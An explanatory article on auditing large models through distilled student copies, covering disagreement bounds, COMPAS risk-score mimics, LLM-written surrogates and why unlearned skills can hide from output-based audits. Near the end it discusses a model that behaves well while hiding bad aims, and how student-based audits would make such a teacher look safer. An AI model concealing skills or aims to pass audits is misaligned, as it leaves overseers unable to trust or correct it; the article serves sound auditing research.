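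For reasoning, a suitable control would be a student pretrained on text without the reasoning traces now found across the web. DeepSeek took this precaution in one reinforcement-learning experiment by using a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first of the reasoning models. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had tuned to follow instructions. The model could not have copied its long reasoning from an earlier reasoning model's text, though it may have learned the component steps from ordinary mathematics.

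## Auditing a large model through a small copy

An auditor may want to use a student model as a proxy for its teacher. The auditor finds some property in the student and concludes that the teacher has it too. This is tempting when the teacher is expensive to run, too complicated to read, or owned by a company that reveals only its outputs.

Whether a finding about the student can safely be applied to the teacher depends on the property being audited. An auditor may want to know what the teacher does, such as whether it rejects more loan applications from women, or what it could do, such as whether it has a dangerous skill that its ordinary answers don't show. The auditor may also want to know how the teacher reaches its answers, meaning which parts of the input it relies on and what computation it performs on them. Distillation trains a student only to match outputs, so the student should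 be most reliable on questions about what the teacher does, although simple arithmetic limits what it can show even there.

### How far the two models' behaviour can differ

Take any behaviour that an answer either shows or doesn't, and run both models on the same inputs. Let a be the share of inputs on which only the teacher shows the behaviour, and b the share on which only the student does. Inputs on which both show it count equally towards both rates, so the teacher's rate minus the student's is

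r_T − r_S = a − b

The two models disagree about the behaviour on a share d = a + b of the inputs. Since neither a nor b can be negative,

|r_T − r_S| ≤ d

If the behaviour depends only on the top class, such as labelling a picture as a weapon, then d is at most the rate at which the two models' top classes differ. The most faithful CIFAR-100 students that Stanton and colleagues trained agreed with their teacher on 86% of test images, so d is at most 14%. If such a student shows a behaviour in 0.5% of its outputs, the teacher could show it in anywhere from 0% to 14.5% of its own.

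The teacher reaches 14.5% only if it shows the behaviour on every input where the two models differ. Normally each model shows the behaviour on some of these inputs, so the differences largely cancel out and the true gap between their rates is usually much smaller. But an auditor is often looking for something unusual in the teacher that the student may have failed to pick up, and then only the teacher would show the behaviour on the inputs where they differ.

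To measure how often the models disagree, the auditor also has to run the teacher, and could simply count the behaviour in the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher shows a behaviour on 0.5% of inputs and the auditor can collect 10,000 of its answers. Counting gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.07 percentage points. The auditor could instead measure the student's rate on millions of inputs and use the 10,000 answers only to estimate the gap between the two models. The standard error is then 0.09 points if the models disagree about the behaviour on 0.8% of inputs, and 0.03 points if they disagree on 0.1%. So for a rare behaviour, the student improves the estimate only if it disagrees with the teacher about the behaviour less often than the teacher shows it.

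A less faithful student can still help the auditor choose which inputs to test on the teacher. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which tests language models for unequal performance across groups, uses a small student this way. The student's own estimate of the inequality matched the teacher's only after about 500 to 750 queries to the teacher, so the audit uses the student to pick a varied set of inputs and takes the measurements from the teacher itself.

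### Rare behaviours and unfamiliar inputs

If a teacher shows a behaviour on one input in 10,000, a transfer set of 50,000 inputs contains about five examples of it. A student that misses all five can still agree with its teacher on up to 99.99% of inputs, and its training loss is hardly higher than if it had learned them. Students can sometimes learn about cases missing from their transfer set, as Hinton's student did with the missing 3s, but only if the teacher's other answers contain information about those cases. A behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase may leave almost no trace in the teacher's answers to other inputs.

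The bound also holds only for the kind of input on which the auditor measured disagreement. A figure of 86% measured on ordinary photographs can't be applied to sketches. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, a distilled student and its teacher disagreed on 62% of sketches. With that much disagreement, a behaviour seen in 0.5% of the student's outputs could occur in almost 63% of the teacher's.

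The obvious remedy is to make the student equal the teacher on every input in some domain, which would reduce d to zero there. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that impose this as a constraint and contrasts them with methods that only seek a good match on a finite sample. Ordinary distillation is one of the methods that only seek a good match, and deep students often fail to match their teachers even on the transfer set.

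### Whose flaw is it?

If a student shows the flaw that the auditor suspected in the teacher, students of other teachers help to show whether it came from this one, as they do with fidelity. If they show the flaw just as often, the auditor learns little about this teacher in particular. If only this teacher's students show it, inheritance becomes much more likely, as with the jet classifiers whose students tended to repeat their own teacher's mistakes.

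This control does not affect the bound, which holds whatever the reason for the agreement. An auditor who only wants to know how often the teacher shows a flaw does not need students trained on other teachers, but they are needed to support a claim that the flaw is specific to one teacher.

### Readable copies of risk scores

An auditor who can't query the teacher may still have a table of its past outputs. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) developed an audit for this situation in *Distill-and-Compare*. They studied risk scores, such as estimates of how likely a person is to commit another crime or default on a loan. For each person, the data included some personal details, the score, and what eventually happened.

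They trained one model, the mimic, to predict the score and another to predict the real outcome. The second model plays the part of a label-trained student. Both were additive models, which people can read because each prediction is a sum of separate contributions:

prediction = h₀ + Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢⱼ hᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a feature of the person, such as age, and hᵢ is a curve that shows how the prediction changes with that feature. The last sum covers pairs of features. For classification, another function converts the total to a probability. Because the two models have the same form, an auditor can subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's to see where the feature is related differently to the score than to the outcomes.

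Tan and colleagues first checked the method on scores whose workings they partly knew. One was a simple formula for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave 3 points if the main reason for the stop was a suspicious object, 1 if a secondary reason was the sight or sound of criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic recovered these weights and gave zero to all other features.

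The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The data contained 16 features, and the police said they used eight of them. The mimic gave weight only to those eight. The outcome model also gave weight to the unused features, which included race and sex, so they contained useful information that the score left out.

The method was less reliable for COMPAS, a proprietary score that predicts reoffending. Compared with the outcome model, the mimic assigned more risk to African Americans and to women, and less to people aged 18 and 19. But it copied COMPAS badly, with a typical error of about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 10. A linear model and a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) did no better.

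Tan and colleagues suspected that the data lacked something COMPAS used. To test this, they compared the errors of the mimic and the outcome model, which should tend to be wrong about the same people if a missing feature affects both the score and the outcome. The two models' errors had a correlation of 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores in the study. A shortage of data was a less likely explanation, because adding 3,000 people reduced the mimic's error only from 2.00 to 1.98, and cutting the training set to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

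The curves are hard to interpret when the data lack a feature that COMPAS uses. If that feature correlates with race, the mimic may attribute its effect to race. The race curve therefore shows only that the scores differ by race in a way the other available features don't explain. That difference matters in itself, but it doesn't show that COMPAS uses race as an input.

### More powerful readable students

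Large language models can now write the readable copy. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, gave GPT-6 Astra access to the predictions, but not the internals, of 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. Astra wrote a formula to imitate each one. On average, its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of a bad outcome), while an analyst's simpler formula accounted for 95.9%. Astra's formulas were harder to read, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's.

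Liu and Yang planted a flaw in 24 of the models, and Astra found it in 69 of 72 audits. This is impressive, but the flaws were large and the prompt listed the three kinds of problem to look for. The planted subgroup errors, for instance, changed the log-odds by 1 for 6% to 13% of patients. Astra missed only the smallest of the planted reversals, which gave a risk factor the opposite of its proper effect.

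A formula this faithful could easily miss a rarer flaw. Astra's formulas were off by 0.126 log-odds on average. If a flaw of one log-odds unit affected one patient in 200, ignoring it completely would raise a formula's average error by at most 0.005.

Astra reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of them against the models. Of these, 60% failed a predefined test, mostly because the effects were real but small, and about 15% described something that Liu and Yang could not find in the model. Each check required only more queries to the model and no data on patient outcomes, so an auditor can treat such reports as leads and test every one.

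Other readable students have more restrictive forms. In *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026), Suh and Jha distilled ordinary neural networks into students on 20 tabular datasets. These students turn each measurement into yes-or-no conditions, combine the conditions with logical operations such as AND and OR, and count votes for each class. The table shows some of their accuracies, with every class counted equally.

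| Data | Teacher | Logic network, labels | Best distilled logic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter recognition | 97.0% | 72.6% | 75.5% |
| Pancreatic cancer | 83.7% | 56.4% | 56.8% |
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 74.9% |
| COMPAS | 68.9% | 66.3% | 68.4% |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 86.6% |

Averaged across all 20 datasets, logic networks trained on labels were 8.6 points less accurate than the teachers, and the best distilled ones were 5.6 points less accurate. The second figure somewhat understates the gap, because it is based on the best test result from four versions of the method.

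A large accuracy gap between student and teacher limits how faithful the student can be. On letters, the two must disagree on at least 21.5% of inputs, so the student is a poor proxy. A small gap constrains fidelity much less. For example, the two COMPAS accuracies are compatible with any agreement from about 37% to 99.5%, and Suh and Jha did not report agreement.

They also trace one decision in full. A student that predicts hepatitis C classified a patient as diseased by eight votes to seven, because one liver enzyme was above its threshold and two others were below theirs. A doctor might find this odd, since raised levels of those two enzymes are common signs of liver damage. But the teacher may not share the student's reasoning. It was 4.5 points more accurate, and may have used other measurements or even classified this patient differently.

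The explanation is much more useful if the hospital uses the student itself, as Suh and Jha intend. They discard the teacher after training, so the auditor reads the model that makes the decisions, without having to infer its behavior from a proxy. The hospital gives up some accuracy to have a model that can be read.

### From the same answers to the same reasons

A proxy that gives the right answers may still mislead an auditor about the reasons for them. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked when an open language model can be used to explain a closed one. They gave 11 models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted one sentence at a time from each prompt and measured how the log-odds of "yes" changed. A large change means the model relies on the deleted sentence.

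For a typical pair of models, one model's log-odds accounted for 72% of the variation in the other's. The figure was 45% for the effects of deleting a sentence and 17% for the effects of deleting a single word. Much of the similarity in the answers arose because both models were often right. When Chlenski and colleagues analyzed the questions separately by whether the correct answer was yes or no, most of the gap between the 72% and 45% figures disappeared.

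Examining the proxy's attention patterns did not solve the problem. The open models had very similar patterns, with one model's accounting for about 90% of the variation in another's, but the patterns were almost useless for predicting which deletions would change a model's answer. An auditor would have been wrong to infer similar reasoning from similar attention.

An auditor can sometimes tell in advance when a proxy will be more reliable. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a count of shared words. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time.

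These models were developed separately, not distilled from their targets, so a distilled student might do better. But distillation on outputs doesn't directly train a student to respond to deletions as its teacher does. Chlenski and colleagues recommend testing a proxy at the level of the claim, so anyone who wants to say which sentences matter to the teacher should delete some and run the teacher again. Even that isn't enough for claims about circuits, because a student can give similar answers with its circuits moved, merged or missing.

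### Skills that the outputs don't show

Hidden skills are the hardest case. Developers sometimes train a model to stop showing a skill or piece of knowledge, which they call unlearning. The skill often returns after a little further training, which suggests that the weights still held most of it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's outputs reveal what its weights still hold after unlearning.

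Researchers trained one model on English and Korean text, and a second with the same architecture on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two gave nearly identical outputs. They also trained a network with random initial weights to match the same outputs. All three models then behaved as if they had never learned Korean.

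When Lee and colleagues trained each model on Korean, the formerly bilingual one relearned it much faster than the others. The fresh network learned about as slowly as the model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened with models that all knew addition and subtraction, only some of which had also learned multiplication and division. So one model can be much closer than another to having a skill, even when their outputs are almost the same and no test of their ordinary answers would tell them apart.

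Lee and colleagues used existing unlearning methods to suppress a skill in a model, then distilled the suppressed model into a fresh network of the same architecture. One method cut a model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.8% to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. With further training, the suppressed teacher regained the skill quickly, but its student took much longer. In some cases the student was nearly as slow as a model trained from the start without any examples of the skill.

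The student's transfer set included Korean text or multiplication problems, but the student could learn little from the teacher's targets for them. After unlearning, the language model's loss on Korean was 12.4, close to the 12.5 expected from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

This helps a developer who wants to remove a skill, but it can mislead an auditor. An auditor who received only the student could try hard to bring out the skill, fail, and wrongly conclude that the teacher lacked it too. Better suppression makes this error more likely, because the teacher's outputs then give the student even less to learn from.

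A later essay by Lee, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, extends the idea to a model that behaves well while hiding bad aims. Lee speculates that a student trained from scratch to imitate this model would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be, not what it actually is". If this is right, distillation might produce a safer model, but auditing that model would make the teacher look safer than it is.

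Distillation sometimes passes a hidden skill to the student. After one unlearning method, the model still had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division, and its student relearned them more easily than the other students did. A skill can also pass to a student that shares its teacher's base model. In *Beyond Owls*, such a student learned from the teacher's probabilities for continuing unrelated lists of words and partly acquired the teacher's skill at a numerical task. Its answers accounted for 38% of the variation in the correct answers, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A student trained only on the words the teacher wrote learned the format of the answers, but its answers accounted for none of the variation.

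Lee and colleagues also tried starting the student partway between the suppressed teacher's weights and random noise, much as Stanton and colleagues did with image classifiers. The less the student kept of the teacher's weights, the harder the skill was to restore, and the more training the student needed to recover its other abilities. At the strongest setting, the student resisted restoration as well as a model retrained without the unwanted data, while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

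The results were less clear for a model with 2 billion parameters and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Distillation made the knowledge harder to restore, but the model scored 4.9% lower on a test of general knowledge, and the overall trade-off was similar to that of other methods. Lee and colleagues think they trained this student too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original model was trained on.

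If an auditor can initialize the student with the teacher's weights, the copy may keep some of the hidden skill. But that auditor already has the teacher's weights and can look for the skill there.

### What each claim needs

| Claim about the teacher | What a student can support | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a common behaviour at a certain rate on ordinary inputs | An estimate, give or take the rate of disagreement | The teacher's answers on a sample of the same inputs |
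| It has a flaw that other models lack | A lead, if other-teacher students don't show the flaw | Direct tests for the flaw in the teacher and in other models |
| It never does something rare, or behaves well on unfamiliar inputs | Very little | The teacher's answers on inputs chosen to provoke the behaviour |
| It relies on certain parts of the input | A hypothesis | The teacher's answers after changes to those parts |
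| It uses a certain circuit | A hypothesis | Patching or ablation in the teacher |
| It lacks a hidden skill | Very little | Attempts to bring out the skill in the teacher, including further training |
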